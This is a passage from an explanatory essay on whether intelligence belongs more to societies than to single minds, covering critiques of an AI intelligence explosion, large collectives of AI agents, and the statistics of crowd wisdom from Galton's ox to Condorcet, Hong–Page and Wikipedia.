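Smith's point has a limit, because speed itself matters. Governments, courts and workers can adapt over fourteen years to a change that would overwhelm them in one. Speed also makes being first more important. A company six months behind its rival has a slightly worse product when progress is slow, but it might be hopelessly outmatched during an intelligence explosion.

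### Which measurements would decide it?

Tadepalli calculates that the most valuable single figure to know is how fast leading AI models are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs in his model, more than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

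Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A randomised trial would be the best evidence for the gain per point of capability. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much progress each group made over several months. If teams with one extra point of capability consistently achieved 20 per cent more, the loop would be above the estimated threshold, and at 3 per cent it would be about as weak as Naam believes. Progress should be measured by completed research, not by the amount of code written. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but research may not have sped up by nearly as much.

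A similar trial could address the dispute over chips by randomly assigning teams different amounts of research labour and computing power. That would be expensive. It would cost less to vary AI labour instead of human labour, and less still to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Ord would also measure the generation time, and suggests that governments might require leading companies to report it. If it fell from twelve months to six and then to three, that would be a warning even if each new model were only modestly better than the last. If it stayed at six months while AI did more and more of the work, something other than research labour would be limiting the pace.

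The companies hold much of this information, but they have a commercial reason to keep it private. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers.

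## Does intelligence belong to societies more than to single minds?

Some critics of the singularity hypothesis think I. J. Good was wrong to treat individual intelligence as the source of progress. People went from stone tools to computers without any great change in their brains, because they accumulated knowledge and learned to work together. If societies, rather than single minds, improve themselves, a single machine working on its own design may be no more able to start an intelligence explosion than a single clever person.

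### The argument from civilisation

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argues that of the billions of people who have lived, none has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He concludes, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reproduces, that one person can't do it in one lifetime, or someone would have done it already. He still expects civilisation to produce superhuman AI, through the work of countless people over a very long time, with their books, computers and mathematics. Each such AI would be no better placed than one person to design a greater one, but it would contribute to civilisation, which would keep improving AI at about the same pace as before.

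The science fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a *New Yorker* essay of March 2021. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the essay examines the assumptions behind the idea that programs could design better and better versions of themselves. Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement happens, but only "at the level of human civilization as a whole", a phrase quoted in *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that mostly agrees with him. Written numbers, for example, did not give their inventors better brains, but they let everyone who learned to use them do sums that had been out of reach, and some of those people went on to invent further tools.

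Heylighen, the theorist of the global brain, had already used the idea against Chalmers in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He argues that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the outside world through senses and movement, so it can't arise in a closed system. On this view, superhuman intelligence can emerge only as a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, and an isolated machine could not outgrow the network it depends on.

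The three versions differ in detail, but they share a line of reasoning:

1. No person working alone has ever designed something more intelligent than a person.
2. All progress towards that goal has come from many people sharing knowledge and tools.
3. An AI, however capable, will be to civilisation what one person is.
4. So no AI can start an explosion by itself, and AI will improve at the pace of civilisation as a whole.

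The first premise is true but weaker than it sounds, because most of those billions of people lived before computers and never had a chance to try. Mind Matters goes further and asks why anyone would expect people who can't design an intelligence to design a machine that can. Chollet's essay doesn't support this, because he expects people to succeed as a group. The second premise is hard to deny. The argument therefore depends on the third, which human history can't establish because it contains no examples of minds that are much faster than ours or that can copy themselves.

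### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In the first premise, "intelligence" means what one brain or program can work out, but in the second it means a culture's store of knowledge and tools. In Chollet's own example, a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a single language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. With the same brain, that person would have achieved far less than a gifted person today. Humanity's knowledge and tools have grown enormously since then, but individual ability has hardly changed.

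Individual ability may still matter a great deal. Brains stayed nearly the same over those 10,000 years, so they could not have explained the change however important they were. In the same way, fields of equal width differ in area only because their lengths differ, even though area also depends on width. Differences between brains have a large effect when culture stays the same, since a chimpanzee that grows up in a house full of books does not learn to read them.

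Chollet also claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky calls this startling and imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that they might progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for their programs to run. If Chollet's claim were true, they would progress at close to the current speed.

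The argument from civilisation exposes a gap in Good's reasoning. Good assumed that a machine cleverer than any individual would also be a better designer of machines. But modern AI systems are designed by thousands of people working together, using chips from other companies and text written by millions of strangers. A machine could surpass each of these people and still be worse at building AI than all of them combined. Defenders of an intelligence explosion need to show that one machine could match an organisation, or that a large number of machines could work as one.

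### AI as a library or a market

In a newer version of the argument, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans think that people misunderstand large AI models when they treat them as intelligent agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number, so a buyer needn't know why copper has become scarce. A large model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

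According to Farrell and colleagues, real agents can perceive a changing world, build new models of it, revise them, and invent new goals. They argue that large models only summarise and rearrange what those agents produce, and that making the models bigger will not change this. If they are right, an intelligence explosion driven by large models would run out of material, because new ideas would still have to come from people.

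Farrell and colleagues are right about where the models' abilities came from, but that doesn't determine what the models can do next. People also learn nearly everything they know from others before they discover anything themselves. The claim that these systems are far from being able to model an unfamiliar world already looks outdated, because GPT-6 Astra usually needs fewer actions than a typical person to work out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Farrell and colleagues did say they saw no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't one day have such abilities.

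Two of the four, Farrell and Shalizi, developed the comparison in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They write that the singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution, and has been messier than anyone could have known. New machines required new ways of organising people. Bureaucracies coordinated huge numbers of workers, and markets let people act sensibly on very little information. These institutions allowed humanity to solve problems on an unprecedented scale, although nobody designed them to think and they have no intentions of their own. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to be another stage in this revolution, easing some problems and creating others.

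Critics cite the Industrial Revolution to deflate talk of a singularity. It broke the continuity of history through changes in tools and organisation, without a superhuman mind. Self-improving AI didn't cause it, so it was not a singularity as most defenders use the word. But anyone who cites it can't also hold that change must be gradual when intelligence belongs to societies.

### An explosion without a single mind

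In a later paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) accept the idea of an explosion but call the picture of one titanic machine mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect the change to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with humanity. Eight billion people would interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. Intelligence would grow as a city does, through more inhabitants and more connections between them.

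Their first argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better brains. Language let each generation build on the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved knowledge out of people's heads and into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, but the accounting system worked anyway, and in that sense was more intelligent than the scribe.

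Primate brains and social groups seem to have grown together. Evans and colleagues cite research by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar for the claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, but his evidence is that primates living in larger groups have larger brains for their size, particularly in the outer layer, the neocortex. Later leaps in intelligence had to be social because nobody could enlarge or copy a human brain. Engineers can enlarge and copy AI systems, so the past is a doubtful guide to how AI will develop.

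Their second argument comes from experiments with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Evans and Agüera y Arcas had worked with other researchers on a study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They found that the chains of thought contained something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. The researchers tested whether this mattered by strengthening the conversational pattern. They report that the pattern, and not just longer thinking, partly explains why these models are more accurate on hard problems. The conversational behaviour increased even when developers rewarded a model only for correct answers.

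This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it counts against the claim that intelligence belongs to societies *more than* to single minds, because one trained network produced all the voices in these debates. If a single system can contain a useful society, a machine doesn't need to join human society to get the benefit.

Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a task, and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can start a smaller group, which disbands when it has solved the problem. This is close to Solomonoff's rapidly growing crowd of artificial researchers, so sceptics and defenders of the singularity describe much the same mechanism.

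### Can AI form a society of its own?

The main reply to the argument from civilisation, which Chalmers made to Heylighen, is that AI need not remain one individual among billions. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, developers can put AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate both the body and the surroundings. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, and that AI could have one too.

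Yudkowsky doesn't see what the word "individual" adds to Chollet's argument. If a mass of computers pursues goals coherently, he writes, it makes little practical difference whether people count it as one agent or a hundred. He also identifies an unstated premise, that no single agent can get much further on a problem than human civilisation has with a great deal of effort. Deep Blue was a counterexample in chess, a game people had studied for centuries. Chollet could answer that building AI is different because it requires factories, data and experiments, but his argument would then depend on those obstacles rather than on a general rule about individuals and civilisations.

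Human groups also have weaknesses that groups of machines might not share. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum with four strong players as advisers. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine poorly, because speech connects them so slowly. One game is weak evidence, and the crowd chose its moves by voting, which is a poor way to follow a long plan. His point about learning is more persuasive. Every person starts from nothing and spends decades absorbing what others already know, whereas a trained AI can be running in a thousand places within minutes.

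*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, builds this possibility into its definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at the human level, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system more capable than large organisations of people. This definition of ASI avoids the gap in Good's reasoning, because surpassing the cleverest individual is not enough to qualify. The report lists four routes from AGI to ASI: making existing systems bigger, finding new kinds of AI, recursive improvement, and large collectives of agents. AI could take several of these routes at once. For instance, agents that together run a research laboratory would also be improving AI.

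Running copies of AI systems is quickly getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade lasted for another, the effective computing power available would grow ten-billion-fold, enough to run more copies of every present-day AI system than there are people. That can't happen in full, because one of the trends is that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold each year. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and ten more years of that growth would multiply spending about 9,500-fold. A more cautious calculation by the same researchers assumes only that chips and algorithms keep improving, so that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a company that can afford 10,000 agents today could run about ten billion for the same money in ten years.

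Ten billion copies, however, have less variety than ten billion different people. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and 10,000 agents make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If the agents think so much alike that they in effect make only 100 independent attempts, the chance is about 1 per cent. A society of copies has to create variety deliberately, perhaps by giving agents different instructions, methods or information, while much of the variety in human societies arises without planning.

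### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 a large group of AI agents solved a problem that human mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite within a finite time. It was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a breakdown can happen, in the version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

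About 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company launched the first agents after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and the agents reached the result about 88 hours later. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

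If every agent ran the whole time, this adds up to 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. A research institute with thousands of mathematicians could in principle put in as many hours, but no one could recruit and train its staff in a few days. The result is hard to reconcile with any argument that AI must advance a difficult field at the pace of human civilisation. It is also a poor fit for the third premise, because the AI worked as an organisation of thousands rather than as one more person.

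But the model may have mattered more than the number of agents. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that the agents ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. That model might have succeeded with a hundred agents, while a weaker one might have failed with a million. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same computing power to one agent, to a hundred and to 10,000, then repeat the comparison with an older model. Without such tests, the case shows that a crowd of agents can succeed, but not that it succeeded because there were many of them.

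The agents also owed a great deal to human society. They started from generations of published mathematics, people chose the problem, and a rumour about other researchers prompted the attempt. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, with much help from AI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompts only after news of their work had reached the company, and that he got no answer when he asked whether its model had trained on his sessions with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says that his recent prompts could not have influenced the model, as Live Science reported that month.

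The proof also did not make AI better at building AI. Unlike mathematics, AI research requires experiments, so 10,000 agents doing it might spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

### A different kind of explosion

The argument from civilisation rules out a machine that thinks its way to superintelligence while cut off from the world. Few people claim that such a machine is possible. Yudkowsky says he knows of no major technical writer in the field, himself included, who thinks problem-solving can go on independently of its surroundings. The argument leaves open an intelligence explosion driven by many connected AI systems with access to human knowledge, though this explosion would take a different form and might happen at a different speed.

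The social view still matters to the question of how fast intelligence can grow. In a commentary on Chalmers, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce vastly greater intelligence without AI. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or only 90 points in three centuries, and that culture took something like 100,000 years to raise the intelligence of human communities by as much as the difference between a mouse and a person. Both sides can agree that societies improve themselves and still disagree about whether a society of machines would do it thousands of times faster.

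The answer depends partly on how well large groups of agents work together. Chollet pointed out that as the parts of a system get smarter, coordinating them gets harder. In the mild case from the discussion of Thorstad's pond, each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Suppose that AI's ability grows by adding agents, and that twice as many agents get only 1.41 times as much research done because they duplicate work and wait for one another. Each doubling would then take 6 per cent longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. Losses of this size are plausible, but no law sets their size, and better-organised agents might avoid most of them.

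Heylighen's point about dependence is also a matter of degree. A society of AI agents would need electricity, chips and repairs, which people supply for now. Yudkowsky answers that an AI able to design proteins at will could build its own biological machinery and do without most of the human economy, but this assumes the AI has already overcome the hardest practical obstacles. Still, a city depends on farms for its food without being limited to what farmers can invent. Dependence gives people a means of stopping AI more than it limits how clever AI can become. Heylighen's global brain consists of people, computers and other technologies, in no stated proportion. A global brain in which machines did nearly all the thinking would still fit his description, and it might fit Good's too.

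Evans and colleagues conclude that policies aimed at a single superhuman mind may target something that never exists. They would prefer to build institutions for AI agents, modelled on courts and markets, in which agents with different roles check one another and people still take part. That would be sensible if there were many independent AI systems, but having many agents doesn't guarantee many independent interests. One company directed all 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes run. If the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer are copies of one model working for one owner, the court offers little protection.

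## When are crowds right, and does being right make them intelligent?

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. About 800 people had paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guessers won prizes. Galton threw out 13 unusable cards. The middle guess, or median, of the remaining 787 was 1,207 pounds. The ox had weighed 1,198 pounds, so *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported the crowd's error as 0.8 per cent.

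Both weights were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean of the guesses was also 1,197, so by that measure the crowd was exactly right. Individuals did much worse. A quarter of them guessed 1,162 pounds or less, and another quarter guessed 1,236 or more.

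The perfect score took some luck, since the mean of 787 independent guesses that varied this much would typically be off by a couple of pounds by chance alone. But the guessers also had almost no shared tendency to guess too high or too low, and that needs explaining. Perry-Coste (1907), a reader of Galton's article, suggested in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* that most of them knew the trade. Farmers and butchers dominated such contests, Perry-Coste wrote, and one local butcher's son, not yet thirteen, was already among the best judges in his district. If so, the most famous example of a wise crowd may be mainly an average of expert opinions. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild, but admitted that he had no facts to test this.

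The usual standard for crowd wisdom, that the crowd beats most of its members, is also easier to meet than it sounds. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that the median beats about half the guesses by construction. If the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median. The paper also describes much of the evidence for crowd wisdom as anecdotal, and anecdotes can become exaggerated when retold. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* states that Galton's median beat every individual guess, but Galton's worksheets show that one competitor guessed the correct weight of 1,197 pounds. The crowd's advantage was that nobody could have identified that competitor beforehand.

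### Why averaging works

A short piece of algebra explains most of the effect. Call the truth T, one person's guess x, and the mean of all the guesses m. Each person's error has two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives (x − m)² + (m − T)², plus a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − T). When these are averaged over everyone, the cross term disappears, because the guesses above the mean exactly balance the guesses below it. What remains, after rearranging, is

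crowd's squared error = average squared error of the individuals − spread of the guesses

where the spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 110 and 130, so that the mean is 110.

| Guess | Error | Squared error | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −20 | 400 |
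| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 30 | 900 | 20 | 400 |
| Average | 10 | 366.7 | 0 | 266.7 |

The crowd's squared error is 366.7 − 266.7 = 100, which matches its guess of 110 being off by 10. Because the spread is never negative, the crowd's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its members. This holds for any numbers, even random ones. But the crowd doesn't necessarily beat most of its members. Here it beats only the person who said 130 and ties with the other two.

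The social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem. Adding diversity doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate because, as Romaniega (2023) argues in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, nobody can change the spread and hold the individual errors fixed when both depend on the same guesses. If the third person says 160 instead of 130, the spread more than triples, from 267 to 867. The average squared error of the individuals rises even more, to 1,267, and the crowd's guess is now 120, which is twice as far from the truth. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. Crowds can fail that way, but a crowd with very diverse opinions can also be badly wrong. Romaniega acknowledges that Page has made this point correctly elsewhere.

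Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose everyone's guess is 10 too high for some shared reason, and each person also makes a separate error of about 30 in either direction. With 100 people, the separate errors mostly cancel and contribute about 3 to the crowd's error, but the shared error would remain 10 even with a million people.

The choice of average also matters. If one person had guessed that the ox weighed a million pounds, the mean would have jumped to about 2,465 pounds, while the median would hardly have moved. A competitor could deliberately raise the mean by exaggerating, but this wouldn't work with the median. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prefer the median largely for these reasons, although the mean happened to be more accurate in Plymouth.

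### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic result for yes-or-no questions comes from Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then the chance that a majority vote gives the right answer rises toward certainty as the group grows.

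If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2 per cent, and adding voters makes the group worse.

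| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem also implies that if each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on some question, the majority of a large electorate will almost certainly get it wrong.

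This result depends on the voters being independent. If two of the three voters copy the third, the group is right 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred more copiers would not improve that. Voters can also lack independence without copying one another. Dietrich and List point out that real voters talk, read the same reports and see the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading.

Dietrich and List repair the theorem by letting the quality of the evidence vary from case to case. Suppose the evidence is good in three cases out of four, giving each juror a 70 per cent chance of being right, and misleading in the fourth, giving each only a 30 per cent chance. On average a juror is still right 60 per cent of the time. A huge jury will get nearly all the good cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches a ceiling of 75 per cent. Dietrich and List prove that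 larger groups still do better as long as good situations are more common than equally bad ones. But larger groups no longer approach Condorcet's near-certainty, because even a thousand jurors who agree unanimously may all have been misled by the same forged document.

### What happens when people see one another's guesses

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on this. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, every individual answer for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for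 the remaining two. They earned money for being close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with anyone.

Lorenz and colleagues report three effects of letting people see one another's guesses. The guesses converged, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer also lay closer to the edge of the range of guesses, so to be sure of enclosing it, an observer had to include roughly one more person on each side than in groups that could not see one another's guesses. The students also grew more confident, although the group had become no more accurate.

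The three guesses of 90, 110 and 130 show how this can happen without anybody being foolish. If each person moves three quarters of the way towards the mean, the new guesses are 105, 110 and 115. The mean is still 110, so the crowd's estimate is as accurate as before, and the individual guesses are on average closer to the true value of 100. But an outsider who consults all three people will hear near-agreement on a range that doesn't contain 100.

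"Undermine" is therefore a strong word for what the experiment found. The collective error didn't rise, and it fell slightly when people saw the group's average. But the crowd became less useful to anyone who takes agreement as a sign of reliability.

The experiment also casts doubt on how wise these crowds were to begin with. Before any influence, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3 per cent of cases. The true number of murders was 198, but the mean guess was 838 because a few people guessed enormously high. Lorenz and colleagues instead used the geometric mean, which multiplies the guesses together and takes the appropriate root, so that 10, 100 and 1,000 average to 100 rather than 370. This gave 174 murders, and on a logarithmic scale the crowd was now closer than the individual guess in 77.1 per cent of cases. The geometric mean is a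 sensible choice when people are unsure how many digits the answer has, though it was still 54 per cent too low for the length of the Swiss–Italian border. But they chose it after examining the data, whereas someone who has to rely on a crowd before the answer is known must choose the average in advance.

Later research suggests that the effect of social influence varies. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) supports the worry about confidence, finding that very confident people were a good guide to the truth before they saw others' answers and a poorer one afterwards. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) concludes from a mathematical model that it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad in general, because that depends on how accurate and how varied the initial opinions were. In *The distribution of initial estimates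 moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect depends on the distribution of the initial guesses as well as the shape of the network, in particular how far a few people dominate it.

Suppose, for example, that one of the same three people is so prominent that the other two move halfway towards that person's guess. If the prominent person guessed 130, the guesses become 110, 120 and 130, and the crowd's error doubles from 10 to 20. If the prominent person guessed 90, the guesses become 90, 100 and 110, and the crowd is exactly right. An influential member can correct a crowd's bias or add to its error, and the members can't tell which has happened from how closely they agree.

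One practical response is to give more weight to people who resist social influence. *Improving Collective Estimations* proposes treating this resistance as a sign of knowledge, and *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that selecting such people has improved collective accuracy. This approach gives up Galton's principle of one vote, one value. It also risks favoring people who are stubborn rather than well informed.

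### Does diversity beat ability?

Averages and votes combine finished answers, but members of a group can also work on a problem by improving one another's ideas. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about this, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". The theorem has been widely influential, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore uses it to argue that democracies make better decisions than small elites.

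The "problem solvers" in the theorem are procedures. Each takes a proposed solution and returns either the same one or a better one, according to a ranking they all share. Each sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution, but another can then improve on the solution where it stopped. They take turns until none of them can improve the result. Romaniega gives a small example with four possible solutions, a to d.

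| Starting solution (value) | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but two copies of Solver 1 that start at a will get stuck at b, while Solvers 1 and 2 together go from a to b to c to d. By the theorem, a large enough group drawn at random will likewise beat an equally large group of the best performers from a much larger draw.

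The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), published in the journal of the American Mathematical Society. She restates the theorem with a die whose six faces each stand for a solver. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers. Keeping the best fifty of 10,000 rolls will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the single best solver. The theorem assumes that all the solvers together always succeed and that no solver always succeeds alone, so its assumptions already guarantee that the first group wins. Thompson adds that the theorem can't guide hiring, as Page suggested it could, because employers don't choose among clones. Ten people painting a house will divide up the walls instead of all painting the same one, as ten copies of an algorithm would.

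Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Solvers searched a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value, for the highest value. Each solver had a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which it tried in turn, moving whenever a step led to a higher value. A team of ten solvers picked at random did better than a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve algorithms. Hong and Page had measured the diversity of two lists by the number of positions in which they differed, and when Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the typical random team. She also noted that one could rename the score "hostility" and conclude that companies should hire people who can't stand each other.

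Romaniega mentions replies to Thompson by Kuehn in 2017 and Singer in 2019. Singer argues that diversity, not randomness, explains the simulation's result. The lists Thompson prints give this some support. Her ten best solvers use only ten different step lengths between them, while the random team uses 19 of the 20 possible. A team gets stuck only when no member has a step that leads upwards, which happens less often with 19 steps than with ten. The official diversity score doesn't capture this, because it treats the lists 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6 as completely different although they contain the same steps. Thompson's test therefore doesn't rule out that useful variety made the difference.

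Thompson is right about the theorem, and the simulation is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a team benefits from members who can get past the points where the others are stuck, which takes ability as well as difference. Romaniega proves a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", by letting one member of the diverse team make one solution worse, which can leave the team deadlocked. However, his able team also includes somebody who can improve on every imperfect solution. Complementary skills help a team in both theorems, and each theorem's slogan depends on its assumptions about the losing team.

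### Lanier's three conditions

In May 2006 Jaron Lanier, whose criticism of cybernetic totalism also covered faith in the singularity, wrote about crowds on the internet. *Digital Maoism* (Lanier, 2006) begins with his own Wikipedia entry, which described him as a film director because he had once made a short experimental film. Whenever someone corrected it, the claim was back within a day. Lanier did not object to Wikipedia as an experiment, but he was alarmed by a growing belief that the collective is all-wise, and by the rise of websites that ranked other websites' rankings with no person responsible for the result. On the day he wrote, one of these sites gave a record for eating ice cream about as much prominence as a serious earthquake in Java.

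Lanier accepts that crowds can be brilliant, and gives the example of students guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar. He proposes that a collective is likely to be smart when it meets three conditions:

1. It does not define its own questions.
2. A simple result, such as a single number, can show how good an answer is.
3. Individuals do much of the quality control on the information it receives.

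If any of the three fails, he writes, the collective becomes "unreliable or worse".

Markets are his main example of crowds being right. Entrepreneurs decide what to sell, which he compares to putting the jellybeans in the jar, and buyers and sellers then settle the price. A committee of customers would design a poor product, and an official who set the price would usually do worse than the market. Journalists who review products provide quality control.

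But markets also produce bubbles, which Lanier cites as examples of collective stupidity, and it isn't clear that his conditions exclude them. In a bubble, companies still issue the shares, the price is still a single number and journalists still write about it. The second condition needs tightening, because no one can check a share price against the company's true value the next day. Traders mostly learn what other traders think, as the students in Zurich did. This suggests that the list should also require independence. Lanier comes close to this elsewhere in the essay when he says that a collective setting prices should be reasonably free of "runaway internal resonances".

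Wikipedia fails the first condition, since its contributors decide which articles to write and what belongs in them. Most of its articles fail the second too, because no single number can measure, for example, how fair a biography is. Yet Lanier cites a 2005 comparison in *Nature* that found Wikipedia about as accurate as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He objects that the comparison used scientific topics, where there is little controversy and knowledgeable graduate students have time to spare. This does limit the result, but the science articles had no single-number test either. So either the conditions are too strict, or Wikipedia is not the kind of collective they describe.

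### Is Wikipedia a hive mind?

Many of Lanier's critics took the second view. The online magazine Edge published their answers in June 2006 as *Responses to Jaron Lanier's essay*. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, denied Lanier's claim that its contributors trust the process to correct every error eventually. He wrote that neither he nor any prominent Wikipedian he knew of believed this or had any particular faith in collectives. He said people write Wikipedia by "exercising the judgment of their own minds", and he agreed with Lanier's closing advice to cherish individuals first.

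Others described how Wikipedia is edited. Clay Shirky, who writes about social software, called "hive mind" a catchphrase for people who don't know how Wikipedia operates, and said that a small group designs and enforces its editorial rules. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, researchers at IBM, found that a few regular editors usually look after each page and argue about it on a public discussion page. On the discussion page for Lanier's entry, they found that someone had already suggested removing the claim that he was a film director. The failed corrections had come from an anonymous address whose user insisted he really was Jaron, and another editor had apparently taken him for a vandal.

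Wikipedia's other co-founder, Larry Sanger, agreed with more of Lanier's essay. When he complained in 2004 that Wikipedia didn't respect expertise, a surprising number of people replied that its success had made experts unnecessary. He called this attitude, which Lanier had also described, "epistemic collectivism" and rejected it. He thought Wikipedia was valuable because it organised a vast amount of mental labour, not because it averaged opinions into something better than an expert's. He also thought nobody had yet solved the problem of getting reliable truth out of such a system. Sanger has since become much more hostile. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* quotes him in 2026 calling the site "more of a mob-rule anarchy than ever" and complaining of groupthink. A banned editor isn't a neutral witness, but his complaint illustrates that rules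 and active individuals don't guarantee independent judgement.

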